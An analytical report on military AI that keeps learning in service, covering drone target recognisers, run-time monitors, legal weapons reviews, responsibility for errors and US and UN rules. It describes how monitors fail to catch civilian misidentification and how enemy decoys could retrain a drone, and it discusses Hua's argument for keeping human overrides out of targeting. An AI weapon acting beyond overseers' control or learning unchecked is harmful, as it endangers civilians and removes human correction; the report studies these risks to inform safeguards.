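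*Periodic reset* needs no trigger, because the system returns to its delivered parameters on a schedule. It matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods in the long image-recognition experiments described earlier. *Expiry* is similar but can remove individual lessons, such as a note about white vans that the software deletes after 48 hours. Both methods limit how long an error can last and how far small errors can build up, but they don't prevent a large error within the period, and they also delete useful lessons. A designer could shorten the period or cap the size of each update, but a small change in parameters can still change an important answer, as when the toy recogniser missed a real tank after its parameter moved by only 0.08.

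*Human approval of each update* ensures that a named person accepts each change before it takes effect, but that person may not understand the change. If 100 drones each produce an update overnight and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 25 hours. A single shared update would be quicker to check, but any mistake the reviewer missed would spread to every drone. The reviewer could also approve a harmful update after checking it only on the case that prompted it, as people often did in the experiment with the ball-collecting agent.

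### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in turning such safeguards into an approval system. Its *predetermined change control plans* let a manufacturer ask for approval of future changes when it first submits a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, assess their effects, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers.

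The plans give only limited permission to learn. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. An FDA draft covering all medical devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, said a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the plan must also include whether software will install changes automatically or a person will review them.

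A similar plan for a drone might allow a unit to train the recogniser on new kinds of netting over vehicle types it already identifies. The plan could require 1,000 newly labelled images, a comparison with every approved version, and a separate test on civilian vehicles. It could forbid the unit from adding a new type of target or lowering the score needed to report a tank. The approving authority would then have examined the limits of the change but not the final parameters.

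The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual requires parts of such a plan, since test plans must state when models train and which regression tests follow. But it does not provide for approving a list of future changes in advance, and no armed force appears to have published a full equivalent of the FDA's scheme.

The medical model would fit between-mission updates and central retraining better than in-mission learning. Hospitals often find out eventually whether a diagnosis was right, though Feng and colleagues warn that for some tests the true answer is hard to obtain. Hospitals also don't face an enemy who adapts to defeat the latest software. A military plan that required 1,000 reliable labels might be sound in principle but leave a unit unable to update anything during an offensive.

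### What a monitor cannot measure

The most serious objection to these proposals is that their strongest guarantees don't cover the errors that matter most, such as mistaking civilians for targets. A monitor can stop a drone at a border because it can measure the distance. To stop the drone from attacking a civilian vehicle, the monitor would have to recognise the vehicle as civilian. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could do this reliably, they could use it to select targets and would not need the learning recogniser.

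Engineers have begun to extend run-time assurance to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, lets the machine-learning and safety components cooperate more closely than in earlier designs. This is promising for avoiding collisions, because a car's monitor can use distance measurements to detect something solid ahead without identifying it. But a drone may have to distinguish a lorry full of soldiers from one full of refugees, and the two can have the same shape, speed and heat. The difference may depend on who is inside or what they are doing, which the drone's sensors may be unable to measure.

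One reply is to use a second recogniser as the monitor. Suppose the learning recogniser mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and a separate frozen one mistakes 5%. If their errors are independent and the drone attacks only when both report a tank, the combined error rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. But if the same features cause errors in both, the combined rate could be as high as 2%, no better than the learning recogniser alone. It is hard to show that the errors are independent, especially if both recognisers learned from similar images.

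The frozen recogniser also blocks useful improvements. If it can't recognise tanks under new netting, it will reject every one that the learning recogniser has learned to find. Letting the learning recogniser override it would solve that problem but remove the safeguard.

A workable compromise is to let learning remove targets but never add them. The drone could learn to reject a new decoy, but it could attack only objects that the frozen recogniser also accepted as tanks. For any given image, learning could then never cause an attack that the frozen recogniser would have ruled out. This limit is firm, but the drone could still repeat the frozen recogniser's mistakes. It also could not learn to find tanks whose new camouflage fools the frozen recogniser, and an enemy could still teach it to ignore real tanks.

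Commanders can also limit the harm from a mistake they haven't detected. They could allow a drone to attack only inside a two-kilometre square, for one hour, with at most two missiles. A drone that had learned to mistake buses for tanks could then make at most two strikes. The square gives less protection if the commander was wrong that no civilians were there, or if any enter during the hour, so it is more useful in open sea than in a town. The drafts in the UN talks also include a limit on changing such mission parameters.

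How firm a limit can be therefore differs from one function to another:

| Function that learns | What a monitor can limit | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Turn rate, tilt, load on the airframe | Whether the aircraft handles well within those limits |
| Navigation | Area, altitude, time in the air | The true position, if jamming or false signals mislead every sensor |
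| Jamming | The jammer's own frequency, power, direction and duration | The effect on receivers that do not transmit |
| Signal identification | How often the system may change a label | Whether the new label is right |
| Target recognition | Place, time and number of strikes | Whether the target is civilian |
| Ranking for analysts | The share of items chosen at random for checking | Whether the ranking is right |

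Flight control and navigation have the firmest limits, provided the sensors work and the aircraft has a safe backup. A jammer can have firm limits on what it transmits, such as a ban on emergency frequencies, even if nobody can predict which jamming technique it will use. For signal identification and target recognition, the only ways to limit the learning itself are to freeze the model or let it learn in only one direction.

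## Who answers for what the system has learned?

People can still be responsible for what a military system learns after they approve it. Responsibility may fall on the developers who designed the learning, the lawyers who approved it, the commander who allowed it or the operator who trusted the result. Who is responsible depends on what each of them could have foreseen, and investigators can establish that only if somebody kept a copy of every version of the system and a record of what it had learned from.

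### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires states parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined but review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty.

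Some decision aids need a review too. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel, Israeli AI systems that suggest people and buildings to attack, count as means of warfare even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that only helps an aircraft navigate.

A traditional legal review covers the weapon's expected use and leaves the choice of targets to the person who fires it. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of a heavy machine gun. The reviewer does not examine the rules on telling civilians from combatants if a soldier fires the gun, because the soldier has to obey them, but if software selects the targets, the reviewer has to examine whether it can do so lawfully. They also imagine a drone that identifies military targets well enough from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres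 through smoke, so the reviewer would restrict its use in smoke.

That restriction is based on measurements of one version of the drone. After a month of learning in smoke, the drone might recognise tanks reliably from 100 metres, which would make the restriction needlessly strict. Or it might have started to mistake buses for tanks at 20 metres, in which case the restriction would no longer protect bus passengers.

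### How to review a weapon that changes

States that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification matters legally. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but letting defensive software pursue an attacker into enemy networks would.

Retraining is harder to classify. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them, and the targeting software may need an update within hours. They suggest that headquarters could review the basic system while lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications. They also want the US Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new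 review, a question that states disputed in the UN talks in 2026.

The retrained software might begin to report lorries carrying tyres as tanks, even though its purpose is the same and the change may look minor. Nobody can tell whether a change is material without testing the new version, so even a rule that requires reviews only after material changes would require a test after every change.

Reviewers could instead examine the learning procedure before fielding and approve everything it could produce. This is unrealistic for a recogniser that can learn any new kind of target, because the reviewers would have to foresee what it might encounter and how it would respond. It is more realistic if the procedure has firm limits, such as a rule that the drone may learn to reject targets but never to add them.

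A third approach, which Sanders and Copeland call for, is to keep reviewing the changes a learning weapon makes to its own operation while it is in service. Lawyers in the field could assess small changes, and the national government large ones. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, divides the work into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it, and then monitor it in service. They would also confirm who is responsible for its targeting functions.

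Buchan disagrees that AI-enabled weapons need continuous review, a view he attributes to *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2022), among others. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Buchan would also require a new review after a material change, and a state can hardly notice that a weapon has learned something material unless somebody is monitoring it.

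Timing is a more serious problem, because a legal review should come before troops use a weapon. If a drone learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it may have acted on what it learned for four days without review. Some weapons lawyers therefore argue that each review should cover what the weapon does now and what it could reasonably learn before the next review. That may be manageable for a drone that learns slowly and within limits, but if 100 drones learn separately, the lawyers may have 100 different weapons to review each time.

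Buchan writes that if technical experts can't show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, a reviewer may have to limit it to defensive tasks, stable environments or direct human control, or keep it off the battlefield. For the drone, a reviewer could approve overnight updates but require crews to switch off learning in flight. An inspector could check that condition fairly easily, but the drone could not adapt quickly enough to an enemy who changed tactics several times a day.

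For target recognition, a sensible review would approve a plan of permitted changes, like the plans used for medical software. It would forbid learning during a mission unless that learning could only rule out targets. Any update outside the plan would need a new review.

### What a commander has to foresee

Troops can use a lawful weapon unlawfully, so a commander has duties of her own in each attack. *Distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on *precautions* requires her to do everything feasible to minimise that harm.

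All three depend on what the attacker knows beforehand. Buchan contrasts a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears rustling with one who fires after learning from intelligence that the enemy is planning an attack from there. The first attack is probably indiscriminate and the second probably is not, even if the bullets land in the same place.

A commander's knowledge of her weapon matters in the same way. Suppose she expects 50 civilian vehicles to pass through an area during each mission, and the approved recogniser mistakes 0.1% of such vehicles for tanks. She can expect an average of one mistake every 20 missions. If learning has since raised the error rate to 2%, she should expect an average of one per mission. Even if she plans carefully, using the old rate would make her underestimate the danger by a factor of 20.

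### Would less human control protect civilians better?

One proposed safeguard is to have a person make a legal judgement about every attack. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that this could lead to more civilian deaths. Commanders have a duty to take *constant care* to spare civilians. Future learning weapons might process far more information than a human supervisor could, and revise their plans as the situation changed. She argues that if human involvement made the results worse, the duty of care could require keeping people out of the decision.

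In her example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, because the situation resembles a familiar one. The resemblance is misleading, and the strike on Y kills more people. (Hua's text says that Y would kill fewer than ten, but this must be a slip, because the weapon's choice would then be the worse one.)

Hua compares her view with those of two other legal scholars. One of them, Peter Margulies, proposes a standard of "dynamic diligence". As Hua describes it, a weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as towns, and people must be able to override it at any time. Margulies does not require them to intervene if the weapon would do as well or better alone. Hua objects that even the option of overriding the weapon could lead to more deaths, as in her example. The standard also has a practical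 weakness because it relies on the weapon to detect when it needs review, and a weapon that has learned to misidentify a market as a military depot may not request it.

Alan Schuller's test, which Hua prefers, is whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law. If they can, nobody needs to approve individual attacks, and behaviour that doesn't affect compliance can be unpredictable. But Schuller adds that people must never hand over lethal decisions so completely that they can no longer ensure the weapon meets this standard. That condition is hard to satisfy if the weapon can change in flight while out of contact.

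Hua considers Schuller's test incomplete because it offers little guidance on how to build such a weapon and doesn't account for the unpredictability that operators add by trusting the weapon too much or overriding it too readily. She would therefore test each weapon with many different operators. She would also require designers to make compliance as likely as feasible, not just reasonably predictable.

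Reliability also depends on the surroundings. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* points out that a sandstorm or strong winds can make a highly reliable weapon unreliable within an hour. If the weapon learns during the mission, it may also have changed in that hour. A commander would have to reapply Schuller's test whenever the surroundings or the weapon changed, and she might not know that the weapon had changed.

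Hua is right that people should judge human control by its results. Suppose a weapon and its supervisor disagree about 100 targets, and the weapon is right about 70 of them. Always following the weapon would cause 30 errors, while always following the supervisor would cause 70. If further updates left the weapon right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, following it would cause 60 errors and following the supervisor would cause 40. To know whether to allow overrides, a commander would need recent evidence of who had been right, which combat seldom provides.

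Hua's main technical example, AlphaGo Zero, is also a poor fit for learning during operations. The program learned Go by playing against itself in training, where every game ended with a clear result. Its success is at most evidence that a well-trained weapon could outperform people, and such a weapon could be frozen before deployment.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible predates most of this legal debate. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people can justly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. In his account, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

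No manual can fully describe a machine that changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child. He doubts that the parents or the manufacturer could have foreseen this. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will sometimes leave nobody to blame.

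The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thought that if a weapon were sufficiently autonomous, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, and it would make no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. But he had in mind machines far more independent than a drone that adjusts its target recogniser.

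The main reply is that people can be responsible for letting a machine learn, even if they couldn't predict what it would learn. The robot dog's manufacturer may not have foreseen galloping, but it could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might speed up, and could have fitted a speed limit. Matthias himself concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He later proposed criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for such machines in *From coder to creator* (2009).

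This reply is strong when somebody took an unreasonable risk, but weaker when everybody was careful. It also changes the accusation, because a commander who allowed reckless learning risked other people's lives but did not choose to kill the people on a particular bus. Hua notes that a learning weapon's unpredictability could make it hard to prove the state of mind required for a war-crimes conviction. The state can still owe compensation for unlawful acts by its forces, even if no individual is guilty. That helps the victims' families, but they may also want a particular person to explain what happened.

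JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with autonomous weapons. For weapons that learn, a lack of evidence could be as great an obstacle to assigning responsibility as the gaps in the law.

### Forty updates and a bus

Suppose a legal reviewer approves a drone's target recogniser on 4 May, together with a plan for overnight updates. The plan requires each new version to do about as well as the previous one on 200 labelled images. By 20 July the unit has installed 40 updates. That night the drone reports a bus as a tank. The operator has eight seconds to look at a blurred infrared image. He approves the strike, and 12 passengers die.

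Investigators run the same image through the approved version and all 40 later ones. The recogniser reports a tank when the score is above 0.70. The table shows two results they might find.

| Version | Score if one update caused the error | Score if it built up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in May | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| After update 22 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| After update 23 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| After update 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
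| After update 39 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| After update 40, in July | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If one update caused the error, the investigators can look up the images used in update 23. They might find that a tired analyst had labelled six buses as tanks. They can rerun the update without those six images. If the score stays near 0.33, they have found the cause, even if nobody can explain how the network works. The analyst made the mistake, but the unit had let the drone learn from one person's labels without checking them, and whoever chose the 200 test images had left out buses.

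In the case where the error built up slowly, the recogniser first reported the bus as a tank after update 39, but that update raised the score by only 0.01. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the person who approved it, because the fault lies mainly in the plan, which compared each version only with the one before. Research on medical software had described this kind of gradual decline by 2019, so the developer and the reviewer could have foreseen it.

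The *developer* is responsible for the learning procedure and for what it told the buyer. If it had tested only five updates in a row and sold the drone as safe for a whole summer of updates, it would deserve much of the blame. If it had warned against making more than ten updates without a full retest, and the unit had ignored the warning, the blame would shift to the unit.

The *reviewer* acted for the state. If she had approved only the May version, the state would have to explain why nobody asked whether the next 40 versions needed a review. But she also approved the update plan, so she has to explain why she thought its limits were adequate. She would have a good answer if the developer had hidden test results from her.

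The *commander* can cite William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, who writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the systems their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits the state has set. This helps her if the updates followed the plan, but not if she skipped a required test or if crews had told her in June that the drone was reporting buses as tanks. If she approved the updates herself, she also took over part of the reviewer's work, and Buchan doubts that battlefield commanders will always have the technical knowledge to do it.

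The *operator* had only the image, the recogniser's label and eight seconds. He would bear more responsibility if the bus's windows were clearly visible, or if the screen had shown a warning that recent versions had labelled the vehicle differently. He would bear less if his unit had told him the drone still carried the version tested in May.

All four may also have acted reasonably. The plan might have compared every version with the original, the test images might have included hundreds of buses, and the recogniser might still have mistaken this bus for a tank. Nobody would then deserve blame, which is the gap Matthias describes. But a frozen recogniser can also make a mistake nobody could have foreseen, so learning in use widens this gap rather than creating it.

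### The records an investigator would need

Investigators could make none of these findings if the unit had kept only the latest version. They would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of every version, and which drones carried it | When the recogniser's answer changed |
| The images and labels behind each update, in order, and who supplied them | What caused the change |
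| The test results, and who approved each version | Whether the unit followed the plan |
| The image, score and version number at the time of the strike, and what was on the screen | What the operator could have known |
| Instructions, warnings and reports of earlier errors | What the commander could have foreseen |

Boothby warns that it may be impossible to find out promptly, or at all, what went wrong in an AI system, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Version records would solve part of this problem, because they could show which update changed the answer and which images caused the change, though not how the network combined them. The records would also have to include any random numbers the updates used.

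Storing the versions would take little space. If a recogniser has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, one version takes up 40 megabytes. The approved version and all 40 updates would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The images would need more space. A language-model aid would also need dated copies of its notes, retrieved documents and saved instructions.

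In-mission learning makes the records much easier to lose. A drone that crashes into its target destroys whatever it has stored, and jamming may stop it from transmitting a copy first. Investigators might then have the software version the drone took off with but not the version it was running when it chose the target. When a drone returns, its unit should not hold the only copy of the log, because members of the unit may be under investigation and could delete it.

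## What do national military rules require?

Few military rules mention systems that keep learning during operations. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, does not, but it requires new tests after any change to a weapon. An international declaration that the United States launched in 2023 accepts such learning as long as it doesn't compromise critical safety features. A French ethics committee came closest to opposing such learning, but only in weapons that also act without a commander assessing the situation. In 2026 the United States ordered its forces to adopt new AI models much faster, but replacing fixed models more often is different from letting a model learn during operations.

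### The American rule on changes

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) is the latest public version of a directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive binds the whole Pentagon, but it is an internal order that the department's leaders can rewrite. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Any limit on learning therefore has to come from the conditions the directive sets.

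The directive's most relevant condition is that after a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Some summaries give machine learning as an example of such a change, which is a fair reading, although the directive itself doesn't give that example.

An overnight update is clearly a change, because someone replaces tested parameters with new ones. For in-mission learning, the rule can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, every adjustment in flight is a change that testers have to examine. They can't do this before the drone next uses its recogniser, so in practice the rule forbids such learning. On the lenient reading, the approved system includes its learning procedure, so a drone that learns is working as designed. The strict reading fits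 the rule's purpose better, since a change in flight can damage a safety feature as easily as a change on the ground. But "appropriate" is vague, and a tester might accept evidence about the learning procedure instead of examining each change.

The directive also leaves "critical safety feature" undefined. An off switch surely counts, and so does a limit on where the drone may attack. It is less clear whether a low rate of mistaking buses for tanks counts. If it doesn't, an update could double that rate and still satisfy the rule.

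Testers must also look for new *operating states*. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For a drone, searching and tracking could be two states. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. This definition suits software whose modes engineers can list. An update to the recogniser keeps the same modes but changes which images make the drone switch from searching to tracking. Whether the update also creates a new state depends, as in the philosophers' definition, on whether the parameters count as part of the system's state.

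The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required "a regression test of the software" after changes. The 2023 text instead calls for the best available methods and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. It also adds requirements that testers confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and that the officials who approve fielding verify that unintended behaviour can be corrected quickly. "Reprogrammed" suggests that people make the change, so the new requirements suit updates between missions and central retraining better than learning during a mission.

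Another addition requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit. In an annotated copy published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, links this wording to the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks. For a drone that learns in flight, these sources would include its own footage and labels, so a unit that did not log them could hardly comply.

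### When senior officials must review a weapon again

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

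Suppose officials approved a drone that attacks tanks under ordinary camouflage. An update for a new colour of netting would probably fall within that approval. If the updated drone also began to report lorries as tanks, its targets would in effect have changed, and the approval would no longer cover it. Under the directive, a modified weapon is compared with the approved one rather than with the previous version, so forty small updates could together require a review even if none of them would alone. This is a sound defence against gradual decline, provided that somebody tracks the cumulative change.

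Many of the weapons that would benefit most from fast adaptation are exempt from this review, though the testing rule still applies to them. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or drones, jammers that use only non-lethal force against equipment, and semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can work fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Such a weapon could avoid senior review even though its software doesn't keep an operator in charge of selecting targets.

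The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so most decision aids fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring targeting software under the directive even when a person makes the final decision.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver, as written, does not cover the section on testing after changes. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so outsiders don't know whether the senior officials have ever considered a weapon that learns in use.

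### The revision that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and no replacement is publicly known, so this analysis uses the 2023 text.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a June letter about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The White House memorandum calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. It does not order shorter tests, but it also does not specify how much testing a changed weapon would need.

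NSPM-11 does not mention learning during operations, but one of its clauses is relevant. No company or adversary may have the capability to "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The drafters evidently had suppliers in mind, since the first remedy they name is a contract clause. But an enemy can also use decoys to modify a drone that learns from what it films. Read literally, the clause would prohibit such a drone unless its owners could detect the changes an enemy had caused and approve or reject them. The drafters probably did not intend this requirement, though it would be sensible for a weapon.

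### The 2023 declaration, France, Britain and NATO

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks states to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in "self-learning or continuously updating" capabilities, and it suggests monitoring as one way to do this. The declaration in effect permits such systems, since the condition would be pointless if states had agreed never to field them. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than a test before use, because it may reveal a fault only after the weapon has acted on it.

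The declaration is not legally binding, and no body checks whether states comply. More than 50 states, including Britain and France, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. NSPM-11 neither mentions it nor withdraws American support.

In France, the armed forces ministry's Defence Ethics Committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that could both change their own operating rules, particularly those for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and act without military command assessing the situation. A drone that learned to recognise new netting within limits set by its commander would not meet this definition. Whether a learning system meets it therefore depends largely on how precise the framework is. The order "Attack tanks in this valley" sets a firm limit on place, but a recogniser that has begun to mistake buses for tanks could appear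 to stay within it. The opinion is advice to the minister and does not bind the armed forces.

Britain's JSP 936, an internal Ministry of Defence directive on AI, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This standard alone does not settle whether a weapon may learn during a mission. An operator who approves every strike without knowing that the target-recognition software changed that morning could claim to be exercising oversight, and so could an engineer who approves every update but never sees a strike.

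NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, and a commander would have to apply these requirements to learning during operations too. The principles are political commitments, and member states write their own rules for weapons.

| Text | In-mission learning | Does it bind? |
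|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not mentioned; new tests after any change, which on a strict reading forbids it | Yes, within the Pentagon |
| NSPM-11 | Not mentioned; no outsider may be able to modify a system unnoticed | Yes, on US agencies |
| Political Declaration | Permitted if critical safety features survive | No |
| French committee's opinion | Opposed if the weapon exceeds a set framework and acts without command | No |
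| JSP 936's oversight standard | Not settled by the standard alone | Yes, within the UK ministry |
| NATO principles | Not settled by the general duty of care | Politically, not legally |

### Orders to move faster

American policy has put growing pressure on the people who apply these rules. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out an agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, which the law firm Holland & Knight calls "AI-first" in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one of them, its AI strategy, the department aims to deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release. NSPM-11 also calls for national security staff to have the most advanced models available "without delay".

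These orders concern replacing one frozen model with another, not learning during use. The schedule follows suppliers' releases rather than changes on the battlefield, so a model released this month may not have been trained on the netting that appeared last week.

Replacing models quickly still causes some of the same problems as letting them learn during operations. Each new version needs its own tests, and a new model in a decision aid may give more weight to notes saved under the old model than the old model did.

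The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software that AI helps to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, which took effect in September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to code for safety-critical functions. The instruction is about code, so it does not clearly cover a model that adjusts its own parameters, even if the adjustment affects the weapon more than a new line of code would.

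A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 does more to speed up approval, though only for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Approvers must also use clearances that other parts of the government have already given. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that the Pentagon later issued a "corrected copy", so details may have changed.

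Much of this is reasonable for equipment that never changes, because a second review of an identical system mostly adds delay. For equipment that learns, the memo's restriction depends on someone noticing a material change without the review. Suppose two bases buy the same counter-drone gun, and each gun learns from local traffic for a month. One now treats large birds as drones, and the other ignores a common type of quadcopter. A third base that relied on the first base's clearance would have clearance for a different version of the gun from the one it owns. The memo does not repeal the directive's testing rule, which would still apply to all three guns.

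That rule depends on people watching fielded systems for changes, which they may not do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI was also short of people. It had permission to hire ten in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

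## What have states and UNIDIR said in the UN talks?

After years of talks at the UN, states have not settled whether a weapon may learn while it is in use. Their most direct attempt is a clause in recent drafts that is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. The clause clearly covers a drone that widens its own search area, but it may not cover one whose recognition system has begun to mistake buses for tanks. The clause was still in the draft on 4 September 2026, the last day of the expert talks, but the draft is not a treaty.

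### A text that everyone has to accept

The talks take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The treaty has 128 parties, and the group decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. According to the United Nations (2025), the group's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the kind of instrument. The consensus rule encourages vague wording, because states that disagree about learning weapons can all accept a sentence that each reads differently.

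### UNIDIR's part

UNIDIR advises the delegates but does not negotiate. Its 2017 paper on the characteristics of autonomous weapons has a section on learning, adaptation and adjustment, words that diplomats often used interchangeably. In 2018 it published a primer on how machine learning works. In 2020, *The Black Box, Unlocked* distinguished between the meanings of "predictable".

More recently, UNIDIR has turned to practical exercises. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four UNIDIR workshops during the last GGE session, in which delegates applied the law of war to realistic scenarios. UNIDIR has mostly given states vocabulary and questions, and has left them to decide whether weapons may learn in use.

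### China's test of "evolution"

China has put learning into its definition more explicitly than most states. Its 2018 paper for the GGE listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It evolves, which means that it learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

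In a 2022 paper, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It considered weapons acceptable if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to belong to the class, so the class is very small. The drone that learns in flight to find tanks under camouflage nets is lethal and may fly for hours without help. But it lacks the other three characteristics, because its operator can recall it, it attacks only what it takes for tanks, and its designers wanted it to learn new camouflage. A weapon with all five would already be unlawful because it would attack people and objects indiscriminately, and few armies would want one they couldn't stop.

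China's evolution criterion would be hard to apply even as a separate test, because the result depends on what people expected. If a developer warns in the manual that the recogniser might learn to report any kind of vehicle as a tank, a recogniser that later reports buses as tanks has not exceeded expectations. A developer who made a precise forecast would be more likely to fail the test than one who warned of everything. Still, the criterion identifies a real concern, that a weapon may change in ways nobody foresaw.

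### Banning unpredictability instead of learning

Since 2021 the ICRC has called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban could cover a drone whose recogniser had been learning for a month without checks, or one whose recogniser was frozen but used in terrain very unlike its training data. It probably would not cover a drone that had only relearned how to fly with a damaged propeller. A ban based on how well people understand a weapon matches the danger better than a ban on all learning would, but states would have to agree on how much understanding is sufficient.

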